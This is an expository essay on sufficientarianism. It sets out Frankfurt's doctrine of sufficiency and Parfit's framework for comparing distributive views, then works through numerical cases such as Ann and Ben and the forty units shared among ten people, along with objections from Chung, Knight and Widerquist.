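# Sufficientarianism and whether a future in which everyone has enough is good enough

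## Equality, priority and having enough

Sufficientarianism is the view in ethics and political philosophy that what matters most about the distribution of benefits is that everyone has enough. Zameska (2020) defines it as a family of views that set a threshold between lives that are good enough and lives that are not, and give special moral importance to where people stand relative to it. The modern debate began in 1987, when the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt put forward a "doctrine of sufficiency" against the ideal of economic equality. Philosophers have since used such thresholds in work on healthcare, education, climate change and justice between generations, as Timmer (2021) notes in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*.

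Sufficientarians compete mainly with utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians. All four camps offer distributive principles, which are rules for comparing ways in which benefits and burdens might fall on different people. Much of the vocabulary comes from Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?*, published in 1995. Parfit imagines several possible outcomes that contain the same people, supposes we know how well off each person is in each outcome, and asks which outcome is better or which one we ought to bring about. He sets aside cases in which somebody deserves more than others or already has a claim to the goods. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that this leaves out nearly everything, since most goods already belong to particular people. Parfit replies that some cases are free of such claims, and that these are enough to start from.

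His opening case comes from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the suburb would benefit the healthy child substantially more than the city would benefit the other. In Parfit's figures, the healthy child would be at 20 and the handicapped child at 10 in the city, compared with 25 and 9 in the suburb. If only the size of the benefits matters, the suburb is better, because one child gains five units and the other loses one. Nagel nonetheless held that it is more urgent to benefit the second child, though other considerations might outweigh that urgency. The four camps disagree about whether he was right, what the urgency consists in, and whether it persists when the worse-off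 child is already doing well.

### Enough of what?

The figures stand for amounts of some good, and it matters which good that is. Egalitarians have debated this "currency" since the late 1970s under the heading "Equality of what?", and sufficientarians face the same question.

Frankfurt framed his doctrine in terms of money, but people mostly want money for the sake of other things, and someone with an illness may need more of it to live equally well. According to Rondel (2016), in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, no serious egalitarian thinks money is what should be equal. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed "primary goods", meaning all-purpose means to a good life such as rights, opportunities, income and a sense of one's own worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) gives the standard objection that people differ in what they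 can do with the same means, for instance because some buildings are inaccessible to them.

Welfare seems closer to what people ultimately care about, but it is a problematic standard because some people have learned to be happy with very little, others need oysters and fine wine, and a few enjoy their neighbours' misery. A fourth option is capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do and be, such as living to the end of a life of normal length. Knight (2021) observes in *Enough is too much* that most contemporary sufficientarians choose either welfare or capabilities.

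Who counts as having enough depends on what the threshold measures. A rich person who is chronically ill may be far above a threshold of money and well below one of health. If the threshold measures contentment, inequality can also matter indirectly, because people may find it harder to be content when many others have much more.

The cases below leave the currency open but follow Parfit in assuming that each unit is a roughly equal benefit to whoever receives it, so that a person who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as one who rises from 9 to 10. The units therefore cannot be dollars, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Without this assumption, we could not ask whether a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, because the benefit itself would be larger. Parfit warns that such figures suggest a precision that well-being does not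 have. The threshold is 100 units, the number Knight uses, but the choice of number is arbitrary.

### Four answers

Utilitarians aim for the greatest sum of benefits, whoever gets them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they prefer a society in which Anna has 1 unit and Bob has 100 to one in which both have 20, because the total is 101 rather than 40.

Egalitarians, in the sense used here, believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Utilitarians can also object to inequality, on the grounds that it causes envy and puts some people in the power of others. To isolate the egalitarian claim, Parfit imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. The gap has no effects, so anyone who prefers that everyone be at 145 because of the gap must think the gap is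 bad in itself.

Most egalitarians value both equality and people being better off, and they weigh the two case by case, without a formula. They still face what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. If a disaster lowers the better off to everyone else's level and helps nobody, an egalitarian has to concede that things are now better in one way.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They can avoid that concession because they don't compare people with one another. They care about each person's absolute level of well-being. Parfit's analogy is altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if no one were lower down. For prioritarians, the marginal weight of a benefit, meaning how much one more unit counts morally, keeps falling as a person's level rises, however high it gets.

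Sufficientarians hold that it is especially important that people have enough, so they give priority to benefiting people below the threshold over benefiting people above it. Like prioritarians, they look at absolute levels, but they treat one level as special. That level has to be more than a practical rule of thumb. In an example of Knight's, a patient needs 100 pills to be free of severe pain, and further pills bring no benefit. Even utilitarians would accept 100 pills as a threshold here, because the benefits stop there. A sufficientarian in the full sense thinks that the threshold matters even where benefits above it are as large as those below it.

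### Ann and Ben

Ann has 40 units and Ben has 120. We can either give Ann 20 more, which leaves them at 60 and 120, or give Ben 40 more, which leaves them at 40 and 160.

A utilitarian would help Ben, because the total would then be 200 rather than 180. An egalitarian has a reason to help Ann, because the gap between them would then be 60 rather than 120. An egalitarian who also cares about the total must decide whether the smaller gap is worth the loss of 20 units.

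Prioritarians can disagree about whom to help, because their answer depends on how steeply marginal weight falls as a person's level rises. Ann's gain is half the size of Ben's, so she gets the help only if her units count on average more than twice as much as his. If marginal weight is inversely proportional to a person's level, a unit at 40 counts three times as much as a unit at 120. Adding up the weights over each gain then gives ln(60/40), about 0.41, for Ann and ln(160/120), about 0.29, for Ben, so Ann gets the help. If weight falls more gently, in inverse proportion to the square root of the level, the sums are about 2.8 for Ann and 3.4 for Ben, so the help goes to him.

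Most sufficientarians would favour Ann, since she lacks enough and Ben does not. Some give her claim lexical priority, which means that no gain to Ben, however large, could outweigh it; others only give it extra weight. The headcount view, which aims to maximise the number of people who have enough, is an exception. On this view neither gift improves the outcome, because Ann at 60 is still short of 100 and exactly one person has enough either way. Later sufficientarians usually avoid this problem by also aiming to get people as close to enough as possible. They favour the gift to Ann because it would reduce her shortfall, her distance from the threshold, from 60 to 40.

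We could face the same choice with both of them above the threshold, Ann at 120 and Ben at 200. Helping Ann would raise her to 140, while helping Ben would raise him to 240.

| View | Ann at 40, Ben at 120 | Ann at 120, Ben at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Help Ben: total 200 against 180 | Help Ben: total 360 against 340 |
| Egalitarian | Equality favours Ann: gap 60 against 120 | Equality favours Ann: gap 60 against 120 |
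| Prioritarian | Ann's units count for more; weight inverse to level favours Ann | Ann's units still count for more; the same weighting now favours Ben |
| Sufficientarian | Priority to Ann on most versions | The threshold gives no reason to favour either |

Nothing has changed for the utilitarian or the egalitarian, including the size of the differences. But for a prioritarian whose weights are inversely proportional to level, the weighted benefits are now about 0.15 for Ann and 0.18 for Ben, and only a steeper weighting would still favour Ann. The prioritarian still gives each unit to Ann more weight than each unit to Ben, and would do so even if they were at 12,000 and 20,000.

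The sufficientarian has lost the reason for favouring Ann, and versions of the view differ on what replaces it. Followers of Frankfurt deny that any principle of equality or priority applies once everyone has enough. Knight points out that they may still pursue the greatest total as a lower-ranked goal, which would mean helping Ben. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, argues that our reasons for benefiting people change at the threshold, which leaves room for some other principle above it. *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes indifference to inequalities above the threshold from agnosticism, which takes no position on them, and reads Shields as an agnostic.

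The main disagreement between the camps is over this second choice. As Rondel stresses, an egalitarian can accept that everyone should have enough and that people who lack it should come first. The dispute is over what, if anything, still matters about distribution once everyone has enough.

### Three senses of "good enough"

Someone who calls the situation of Ann at 120 and Ben at 200 "good enough" might mean that justice requires nothing more. Timmer defines sufficientarianism as the view that justice requires that everyone has enough. On this view, Ann has no complaint, because nobody is withholding anything she is owed. But she could still gain from being at 140, and the world could be better if she were.

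A second meaning concerns the value of the outcome. Zameska states several versions of sufficientarianism as rankings of states of affairs and shows how much they differ above the threshold. On the headcount view, an outcome in which two people are each at 110 is as good as one in which they are each at 10,000 (Zameska's figures, multiplied by ten to fit a threshold of 100). On Zameska's revised view, the better outcome is the one with fewer people below the threshold. Ties are broken first by the smaller total shortfall and then by the greater welfare above the threshold, so the outcome with both people at 10,000 is better. But a ranking gives only an order, so it doesn't show whether the worse outcome is nearly as good or far worse.

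The phrase can also mean that we may settle for this outcome, whether or not it is the best we could get. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whose version Zameska discusses, holds that we have no moral duty to produce further gains in happiness above a certain limit, though we may do so if this leaves nobody below the limit worse off. Someone could accept this and still think that the pair at 10,000 are in a much better state of affairs than the pair at 110.

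Claims about what is better, what is just and what we ought to do are easy to confuse, and Parfit's work on equality shows why they should be kept apart. He distinguishes "telic" views, on which inequality makes an outcome worse, from "deontic" views, on which our concern is only with what we ought to do. *Equality and Priority* (1997), the shorter version of Parfit's lecture, considers inequality that nobody can help, such as differences in inborn talent. If injustice requires wrongdoing, this inequality is not unjust, but a telic egalitarian will still think it bad. An act can also be wrong even if it leads to a better outcome. Many people believe that it would be wrong to kill one person as a means to saving many from a natural disaster, while agreeing that more deaths make the worse outcome. Economists and philosophers who work on welfare often address only value or only choice. Stefánsson's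 *Should welfare equality be a global priority?* discusses only which distributions are better and leaves open what anyone should do about them.

Most sufficientarians have written about justice, and often about what a state owes its citizens. Knight notes that others present sufficiency as a theory of value or of morality in general, and he thinks his own arguments about justice would convert easily into those terms. Treating these theories as interchangeable may be harmless when we compare policies, but it is riskier when we judge a whole future, because a future could wrong no one and still be far less good than it might have been. To judge a future, we need to know both how good it is and whether it would be permissible to choose it.

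*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future in which everyone has enough, a "Common-sense utopia" of free and wonderfully happy people, and argues that it might still miss much of the value within reach. If a future brings everyone above the threshold, is it nearly as good as any other that people could bring about? And if a better one is possible, may they accept the one in which everyone has enough?

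## Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency

Frankfurt published "Equality as a Moral Ideal" in 1987 and later revised it as *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal*, the first half of his book *On Inequality* (2015). He argues against economic egalitarianism, the doctrine that it is desirable for everyone to have the same income and wealth. His alternative, the doctrine of sufficiency, is that what matters morally about money is that everyone has enough. Mulligan (2015), in *On Harry Frankfurt's "Equality as a Moral Ideal"*, calls the argument a standard objection to egalitarianism.

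Frankfurt does not object to equality as a policy. More equal incomes might promote other social goods, and aiming at equality might be the most practical way of getting everyone to enough. But he denies that equality matters for its own sake. In 1987 he wrote that differences in wealth would be "of no moral consequence" in a society where nobody lacked enough. The 2015 version uses the slightly softer phrase "no special or deliberate concern". It also opens by accusing the very rich of "economic gluttony" and calls for less excessive affluence as well as less poverty. This is consistent with rejecting equality, because Frankfurt is comparing what rich people have with what they need. But it goes beyond the doctrine of sufficiency, which is about having too little.

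### The cost of comparing

Frankfurt first objects that a preoccupation with equality is bad for people. He argues that how much money someone needs depends on the life that person would sensibly want, not directly on other people's incomes. People who think equality matters for its own sake are tempted to set their ambitions by what others have, and they stop asking what they themselves care about, which Frankfurt calls alienating. He thinks this preoccupation has also harmed philosophy, because an equal share is easy to calculate and philosophers have neglected the harder question of what it is to have enough.

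Mulligan illustrates the point with Sophie, who gets exactly as much of some good as her plan of life requires. She is content until she learns that Bill has more. But Bill may be dissatisfied because he wanted even more, and he may have given up more of other things to get what he has. Sophie can learn very little about whose life is going better by comparing their shares of this one good.

Frankfurt makes some exceptions. Other people's circumstances can show us what is possible, and anyone who has to compete with others needs to know what their competitors can spend. The second exception could be wide, since money can buy influence over elections, something Frankfurt himself wants laws to prevent.

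Rondel, drawing on the political theorist Robert Goodin, raises the larger objection that this is advice about how to live, whereas egalitarians are mostly concerned with institutions. A person who keeps comparing incomes may lose sight of what she really wants, but this risk doesn't apply to a tax office, which has no personal wants.

Weithman, in a review of *On Inequality*, traces the problem to the unstated premise that people are entitled to whatever they should care about receiving when they assess their own resources. Without this premise, Frankfurt's claims about how people should think about their own money don't establish how a society should distribute money. People might be right to ignore their relative shares because they trust that just institutions have already made those shares fair. Weithman suggests Frankfurt could defend the premise by appealing to respect for each person's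 particular needs and capacities. But this looks more like the care parents show when they divide things among their children, which they can do because they know their children well. To do the same, a state would have to collect far more information about its citizens than it could or should.

### Does an extra dollar always do less?

Some people favour equal incomes because they expect them to produce the most total satisfaction. The economist Abba Lerner argued for this from the principle of diminishing marginal utility, which holds that each extra dollar brings its owner less satisfaction than the one before. If this is true of everyone, and everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same amount of money, then moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one adds more satisfaction than it takes away, so the total is highest when incomes are equal.

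Frankfurt thinks both assumptions are false. People differ in how much they get out of money, because some enjoy things more than others and some have physical or emotional difficulties that limit their satisfaction. He accepts that people tire of particular goods, but they can then spend their money on something else. Some pleasures also require "warming up" before people can appreciate them. And people who save may reach what he calls a utility threshold, where the last dollar brings more satisfaction than all the earlier ones together. A collector who buys the final item in a set of twenty may get more from it than from any of the others.

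Another of his examples is a consumer who loves buttered popcorn but gets little from plain popcorn and even less from butter alone. Suppose the popcorn and the butter cost the same, and that popcorn alone gives 2 units of satisfaction, butter alone gives 1, and the two together give 10 (the numbers are not Frankfurt's). Buying the popcorn brings 2 units and then buying the butter adds 8, so marginal utility rises. If there are two such people and enough money for two purchases, an equal split buys each of them plain popcorn, for a total of 4 units, while giving all the money to one produces 10.

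Such cases refute the claim that marginal utility always falls, but it might still fall over most of the range that matters when money moves from rich to poor. According to course notes from Pomona College, economists infer the decline from what people do. For example, people buy insurance, which suggests that they are risk-averse, and risk aversion is equivalent to declining marginal utility of money.

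Frankfurt also argues that redistribution raises prices because people who used to be poor buy more while the supply of goods stays the same. People in the middle can then no longer afford their usual standard of living, so he concludes that total utility does not increase. But his premises show only that losses in the middle would offset some of the gain, and he doesn't estimate how much.

Even if Frankfurt is right about all of this, he has only defeated the argument that equality is a means to the greatest total utility, which people who value equality for its own sake never relied on.

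### Ten people and forty units

In Frankfurt's best-known example against equality, ten people need a resource such as food or medicine. Each needs at least five units to survive, and there are only forty units. If the units are shared equally, each person gets four and all ten die. If eight people get five units each, they survive and the other two die. Frankfurt says it would be grotesque to insist on equal shares here. He adds that it would also be unreasonable to allow some people to be better off only if this benefits the worst off, since saving the eight does nothing for the two who die.

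Now suppose there are forty-one units. After eight people have received five each, one unit is left over. Frankfurt denies that it should go to one of the two people with nothing, because a person who needs five units will die with one, and perhaps more slowly and painfully than with none. The unit might as well be kept in reserve, thrown away or given to one of the survivors. The case for giving it to someone with nothing rests on the principle that nobody should have more than enough while others have less than enough. Frankfurt thinks this principle is plausible only because we assume that giving resources to people who lack enough must make them better off.

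Frankfurt doesn't claim that getting closer to a threshold without reaching it is always useless. It may improve someone's chances of reaching the threshold later, or bring some benefit of its own, as when a collector enjoys adding to a collection he'll never complete. Rondel thinks getting closer is virtually always better, and that having almost enough food is far better than being chronically malnourished. The forty-first unit is useless only because Frankfurt stipulates a sharp cut-off between life and death, and few goods have such a cut-off.

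The example is also decisive only against someone who cares about equality and nothing else, and most egalitarians would save the eight.

### Less than others, or too little?

Many people have no argument for equality and simply find inequality offensive. Frankfurt suspects that they misunderstand their own reaction. He thinks the situation of poor people disturbs us because they have too little, not because others have more. His evidence is that the gap between the well-to-do and the extremely rich doesn't disturb us. Many egalitarian academics think they have roughly enough money and don't much mind that others have more, and they would be appalled if their children grew up worrying about who had more.

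Frankfurt says the same about Nagel's two children. The handicapped child's needs are more urgent because the child's condition is bad in absolute terms, and they would be just as urgent if the other child were also doing badly.

Egalitarians and sufficientarians would both expect us to be disturbed when the worse-off person is also poor, so we can't use these cases to decide which of them is right. Comparing the well-to-do with the extremely rich is a better test, and many people probably do react as Frankfurt says. The behaviour of academics is weaker evidence, since you can be relaxed about earning less than your neighbour and still think it unfair that a stranger earns less than hers. Critics have produced cases in which inequality seems unfair even though everyone has enough, and these have become the main objection to what Paula Casal named the negative thesis.

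### What counts as enough

Frankfurt uses "enough" to mean only that someone has met a standard, not that any more would be too much. You have enough money if you are content with what you have, or if it would be reasonable for you to be. If something is wrong with your life, you do not blame it on having too little money, or could not reasonably do so.

Frankfurt's standard for having enough is much higher than survival. He says that people "are not generally content with living on the brink", and that someone with barely enough does not have enough in his sense. Husi (2016), in *The Inauthenticity of Equality*, describes the doctrine as a concern with whether people can meet their basic needs, which is well below Frankfurt's standard.

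Some people with enough money are not unhappy at all. Others are unhappy because they lack love or a sense that life is meaningful, or because they dislike their own character, and more money would not help.

Frankfurt says that extra money can still be worth having. A contented person might enjoy what it buys, and her life would be better in that respect, so money still has positive marginal utility for her. She might even give up some leisure to earn more. But she has no "active interest" in having more. She doesn't resent her situation and makes no great effort to improve it. The distinction is not very clear, because someone who regularly gives up her evenings for extra pay seems to have a fairly active interest in it.

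Frankfurt argues that being satisfied is itself an excellent reason for having little interest in change, against the objection that it is irrational to be content with less satisfaction than you could have. If a man deeply and happily loves a woman who is altogether worthy, we don't criticise him for not having done even better. Philosophers call this attitude satisficing. Frankfurt defends people who take it towards their own lives, even if an improvement would benefit them.

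### Surviving and being content

Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, points out that Frankfurt's example conflicts with his own definition of "enough". A person who gets exactly five units has just enough to survive, and so does not have enough in Frankfurt's sense. Chung therefore gives each of the ten people two thresholds. Everyone needs five units to survive, but the amounts they need to be reasonably content are 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12.

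Frankfurt suggested responding to scarcity by giving enough to as many people as possible, which is the headcount view. The six people who are easiest to satisfy need 6 + 6 + 6 + 7 + 7 + 8 = 40 units in total. Giving them enough uses up the whole supply, so the other four die.

| How the forty units are distributed | Survivors | People with enough |
|---|---|---|
| Four units to each person | 0 | 0 |
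| Five units to each of eight people | 8 | 0 |
| Enough for the four easiest to satisfy, five units to each of three others | 7 | 4 |
| Enough for the six easiest to satisfy | 6 | 6 |

Chung discusses all of these except the mixed distribution that saves seven, which shows that each step involves a trade-off. Under the headcount view, two more people die than if eight were saved, so that six can have more than they need to survive. Chung reasonably finds this hard to justify.

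In a passage that Chung quotes from the 1987 paper, Frankfurt says that giving enough to as many people as possible is "especially compelling" when enough is what people need to avoid catastrophe. This suggests that the policy is less compelling when the two differ, but he doesn't say what we should do then.

Robert Huseby offers a possible repair with two thresholds, one for survival and one for contentment. People below the upper threshold have absolute priority over people above it, and people below the lower threshold have strong priority over people between the two. This would save eight people. Chung objects that it would also waste resources. Suppose one person has seven units and is content, another has nothing and needs five to survive, and we have one unit to give away. Huseby's view seems to require us to give it to the second person, who will die anyway. But this follows only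 if people below the threshold have priority in receiving resources. If they have priority in receiving benefits instead, the unit need not go to the second person, because it would do them no good.

Chung also considers adding a proviso inspired by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, so that we should give as many people enough as possible unless this would violate a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A principle against causing more deaths than necessary would presumably qualify, so we would save eight. But an egalitarian could add the same proviso and would also save eight. If so, scarcity gives us no particular reason to prefer sufficiency to equality.

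Chung then returns to Nagel's children. As Frankfurt describes the case, the healthy child is happy in the suburb but would find life in the city "positively disagreeable", while the other would still be miserable there, only less so. One child has enough in the suburb, and neither would in the city. The headcount view therefore favours the suburb, although Frankfurt claimed that sufficiency explains why the family should choose the city.

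Suppose instead that the healthy child would remain content in the city. Then exactly one child has enough wherever the family lives. Chung thinks that Frankfurt would still permit the move to the suburb, because the other child's gain from living in the city, like the forty-first unit, would not get anyone over a threshold. This seems unfair to Frankfurt. The forty-first unit does nothing for a person who is going to die, whereas living in the city would make the other child less miserable, and Frankfurt accepts that such gains can matter.

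Still, Frankfurt has no principle on which the family should choose the city. Chung argues that he would have to give priority to the worse off even when they don't cross a threshold, and that his doctrine would then virtually collapse into prioritarianism. But a sufficientarian could give more weight to the worse off only below the threshold, while prioritarians do so at every level. Chung's proposed fix is also too weak for the original case, because it would help the worse off only after as many people as possible had enough, and maximizing that number already requires choosing the suburb. Anyone who agrees with Nagel about that case has to accept that relieving misery can matter more than the number of people who have enough.

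### Content with very little

Rondel argues that contentment can set the standard for having enough too high or too low. A tycoon with a pathological desire for more money would never have enough. A sharecropper trapped in debt to his landlord would count as having enough, though he is satisfied only because he hasn't realised that wages are higher up north. Rondel takes the second example from Goodin.

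New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people often lower their hopes to fit what they expect to get. It questions whether contentment matters in itself if it adapts so easily. A government that cared only about contentment could bring people up to the threshold by lowering their expectations, without giving them anything.

Frankfurt recognizes this danger. He says that discouraged people may settle for too little, and that we can't assume a person's life is fulfilling because she doesn't complain. But he adds that when people adjust their desires to their circumstances, it doesn't always mean something has gone wrong. This seems right, since people who come to terms with getting older are often wise to do so.

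His definition also gives him an answer, because whether people have enough depends on what it would be reasonable for them to be content with. It would presumably be unreasonable for the sharecropper to be content with debt bondage, or for the tycoon to be dissatisfied with a fortune. Frankfurt says that reasonable contentment can rest on an intelligent and conscientious evaluation of your own life and what is important to you, and that you needn't compare your situation with alternatives you might plausibly aspire to. This won't help the sharecropper, who doesn't know about the alternatives. He could reflect carefully on his own life for years without finding out about wages up north. To explain why he doesn't have enough, Frankfurt would have to allow some of the comparisons he wanted to exclude, at least those with what else was possible.

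Weithman raises a related problem that would remain even if everyone were well informed. What people find satisfying depends partly on the opportunities they had. Two people might be equally satisfied although one had far fewer options. As long as both lives are good enough, a sufficientarian does not object to the difference.

### From money to well-being

Frankfurt extended his view beyond money, towards the broader thresholds of later sufficientarians. In the second half of *On Inequality*, Rondel reports, he denies that equality of welfare, opportunity or rights is valuable in itself, and says that bad lives are an evil because they are bad, whether or not other people have better ones. But several of his arguments don't work once we measure well-being directly.

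The forty-first unit shows that a resource can be useless to someone who doesn't have enough of it, but a unit of well-being is by definition a benefit. If Ann's well-being is at 40 and the threshold is 100, raising it to 41 makes her life better, even though she still doesn't have enough. Ignoring gains below a threshold of well-being therefore requires a different argument.

Utility thresholds don't carry over either. They are points at which an extra dollar produces an unusually large gain in satisfaction, so if we measure satisfaction itself, we have already counted that gain. In the popcorn example, the second purchase counts for 8 units, and there is no further jump to explain. Someone could still hold that raising a person from 99 to 100 matters more than raising them from 98 to 99, but this is a moral claim about well-being, and facts about how spending produces satisfaction don't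 support it.

A society in which everyone had enough money could still contain a great deal of misery. A threshold of well-being would avoid this, but it would need a new definition of "enough". Frankfurt asks whether more money would make a person significantly less unhappy, and for someone who is lonely it may not. But more well-being would, almost trivially, make an unhappy person less unhappy.

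Frankfurt's remarks about satisfaction may be more useful here. He describes reasonable people who feel that their lives are good enough and don't think it important that their lives be as good as possible. That could serve as a standard for well-being, but it only describes how people feel about their own lives. Someone else who could make those lives much better might still have a reason to do so. Frankfurt accepts that a contented person's life can improve when she gets more money. If she gets more well-being, her life improves by definition. So his arguments give no reason to think that a world in which everyone is at 100 is about as good as one in which everyone is at 10,000, even if everyone at 100 would be content.

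## The positive thesis: what it is to give priority to enough

In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal split views like Frankfurt's into two claims. Her positive thesis stresses "the importance of people living above a certain threshold, free from deprivation", while her negative thesis denies that certain further distributive requirements matter. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* states the positive thesis as the claim that we have particularly weighty reasons to ensure that people get enough of some goods. These reasons must also be non-instrumental. Someone who wants to lift people out of poverty only because poverty causes crime doesn't hold the positive thesis.

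The thesis leaves open whom to help first when we can't get everyone to the threshold, and how much people above it should give up for people below it.

### Three ways of counting

Suppose the threshold is 100, as before, and Carla is at 99, David at 60 and Emma at 1. We can help only one of them, and our help would take Carla to 100, David to 99 or Emma to 35.

A person at level w has a shortfall of s = 100 − w if w is below 100, and s = 0 otherwise. Sufficientarians can then rank outcomes in at least three ways:

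- The headcount view maximises N, the number of people for whom s = 0.
- The total-shortfall view minimises S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ.
- A weighted-shortfall view gives deep shortfalls extra weight. One simple way is to square them and minimise Q = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

| Whom we help | Carla, David, Emma | N | S | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99, 60, 1 | 0 | 140 | 11,402 |
| Carla | 100, 60, 1 | 1 | 139 | 11,401 |
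| David | 99, 99, 1 | 0 | 101 | 9,803 |
| Emma | 99, 60, 35 | 0 | 106 | 5,826 |

On the headcount view, we should help Carla, because nobody else can reach 100. On the total-shortfall view, we should help David, who would gain 39 units, compared with Emma's 34. If we square the shortfalls, Emma comes first because she is so much worse off. All three answers are consistent with the positive thesis.

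Zameska points out that the total-shortfall view, oddly, ignores how a given shortfall is spread. If the threshold is 100, two people at 50 have a total shortfall of 100, and so do two people at 90 and 10. Squaring each person's shortfall before adding gives 5,000 in the first case and 8,200 in the second, so the second counts as worse. Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby, two leading sufficientarians, get a similar result by applying prioritarianism below the threshold.

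But squaring also changes the threshold's role. Raising Emma from 1 to 2 lowers Q by 197, while raising Carla from 99 to 100 lowers it by only 1. The weight of a benefit shrinks toward zero as its recipient approaches the threshold, and crossing the threshold carries no extra weight, whereas on the headcount view only crossing it matters.

### Helping the person who is nearly there

The headcount view makes sense in Frankfurt's example of ten people and forty units, where someone who gets less than enough of the resource dies anyway. It is much less plausible when every unit is a benefit. Shields and several other philosophers object that in such cases it implies we should choose a small gain for someone better off over a large gain for someone worse off. Knight calls this the inverted priority objection. Suppose 100 units is enough, and we can raise one person from 99 to 100 or another from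 1 to 99. On the headcount view we should choose the first, although the second gain is ninety-eight times as large. We should even take the last unit from the person at 1 if that would raise the other person from 99 to 100.

The philosopher Richard Arneson gives a more extreme case, which Zameska discusses. Millions of people lead lives of "hellish quality". We could raise all of them close to the threshold but not to it, or we could give one person just below the threshold the tiny benefit needed to reach it. The headcount view implies that we should help the one person.

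Zameska's revised view also puts the number of people below the threshold first, so it gives the same answer. Zameska accepts this because the alternatives have counterintuitive implications too. In a case from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, 100,000 young people have a deadly disease. We can cure one of them, or give all of them one very pleasant day before they die. Benbaji stipulates that the pleasant days add up to more utility than the cure. Prioritarians would then have to choose the pleasant days, and so would sufficientarians who only weight benefits below the threshold. With enough patients, they would have to choose one pleasant minute for each patient over curing one of them. Zameska finds this at least as counterintuitive as Arneson's case.

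It may well be right to cure the patient, but that doesn't support the headcount view. The cured patient gains a whole life, whereas the person who crosses the threshold in Arneson's case gains almost nothing. Someone who thinks that many small benefits can't outweigh a very large one would cure the patient and also help Arneson's millions. Zameska notes that the philosophers Larry Temkin and Caspar Hare share the intuition about the patient without endorsing sufficientarianism.

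### Any shortfall before any surplus

Sufficientarians who try to get people as close to enough as possible avoid inverted priority. But, as Knight shows, most of them give this aim lexical priority, so benefits above the threshold can only break ties.

Crisp gives absolute priority to people badly enough off to call for an impartial spectator's compassion. Martha Nussbaum, who measures sufficiency in capabilities, holds that justice requires a basic level of capability. Knight's "excessiveness objection" is that any such priority demands too much. In each of his four cases, lexical priority favours the second outcome because it raises someone from 99 to at least 100, the sufficiency threshold.

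| What the priority overrides | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benefits | 200, 99 | 100, 100 |
| Number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | Eleven people at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Saints at 200, sinners at 99 | Saints at 100, sinners at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | 200, 200, 99 | 300, 100, 100 |

The result in the second case would be the same if ten billion people, rather than ten, were at 200. In the third case, the saints work tirelessly at useful jobs, while the equally talented sinners lounge around or burn down their own houses. Knight stipulates that the saints deserve 200 and the sinners 90.

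Knight thinks the fourth case is new. The complaint is that one person drops from 200 to 100 while another rises to 300, not that the second outcome wastes benefits, since the totals are almost the same (499 and 500). A sufficientarian who thinks distribution above the threshold is irrelevant will probably be unmoved. The first two cases are harder to dismiss because they require only that benefits above the threshold are worth something.

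Crisp can reply to the first case that he gives absolute priority only to benefits that are not trivial, and a rise from 99 to 100 may be trivial. But the philosopher Nils Holtug points out that the difference between a trivial and a non-trivial benefit can be very small. At some point, a tiny increase in a benefit's size would take it from having almost no weight to outweighing any benefit above the threshold.

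Sufficientarians can also attack the idea that many small benefits add up. Huseby objects that prioritarians must let enough minor disappointments outweigh one person's excruciating, lasting pain. Knight answers with the example of an airport that can either overhaul its shabbiest terminal safely or replace it. A new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably suffer serious injuries. Knight thinks building it would be justified, and concludes that small benefits can sometimes outweigh severe harms.

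This example is less decisive than it seems. Before construction starts, each worker faces only a small risk, and people often accept small risks for small benefits. If we knew in advance which workers would be crippled, far fewer of us would approve of the project. Knight would attribute this to a bias towards identified victims, but a critic could equally say that thinking in statistics keeps us from seeing what we are doing to the workers.

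### How a minimum becomes a maximum

Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that lexical priority would commit the whole economy to bringing people up to the minimum. He says he is attacking the negative thesis, not the positive one, but he defines the negative thesis to include the kind of priority at issue here, on which no number of trivial benefits to well-off people can outweigh a significant benefit to someone badly off.

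Sufficientarianism seems to ask for something demanding but achievable. A society provides a decent minimum and can then spend the rest as it likes. Widerquist thinks this is right if low income is the only thing that keeps people below the threshold. But illness, disability, accidents and crime also do so, and he makes three assumptions about them, for which he offers no evidence but which he considers uncontroversial:

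1. We can give every healthy person enough income.
2. We can't bring every sick or injured person up to the threshold, even if we spend everything we have.
3. Further spending on health and safety always brings some more people up to the threshold.

Suppose we lower the speed limit by one mile per hour. Most drivers lose a little time, and a few people escape death or serious injury. If the change leaves anyone short of income, we can compensate them with money, which we can't do for someone who has died in a crash. So lexical priority requires us to lower the limit. The same argument applies to each further reduction, until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars left, or slower traffic harms the economy so much that it pushes more people below the threshold than it saves.

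Widerquist also uses one of Crisp's examples against him. Crisp thinks we should relieve a few people's pain rather than give a chocolate to each of any number of rich people. But lorries that deliver chocolate sometimes hit people, so Crisp's view implies that we should close the chocolate industry. If we kept making such choices, we would eventually spend everything above the threshold on harder and harder cases, and no one would have more than the social minimum.

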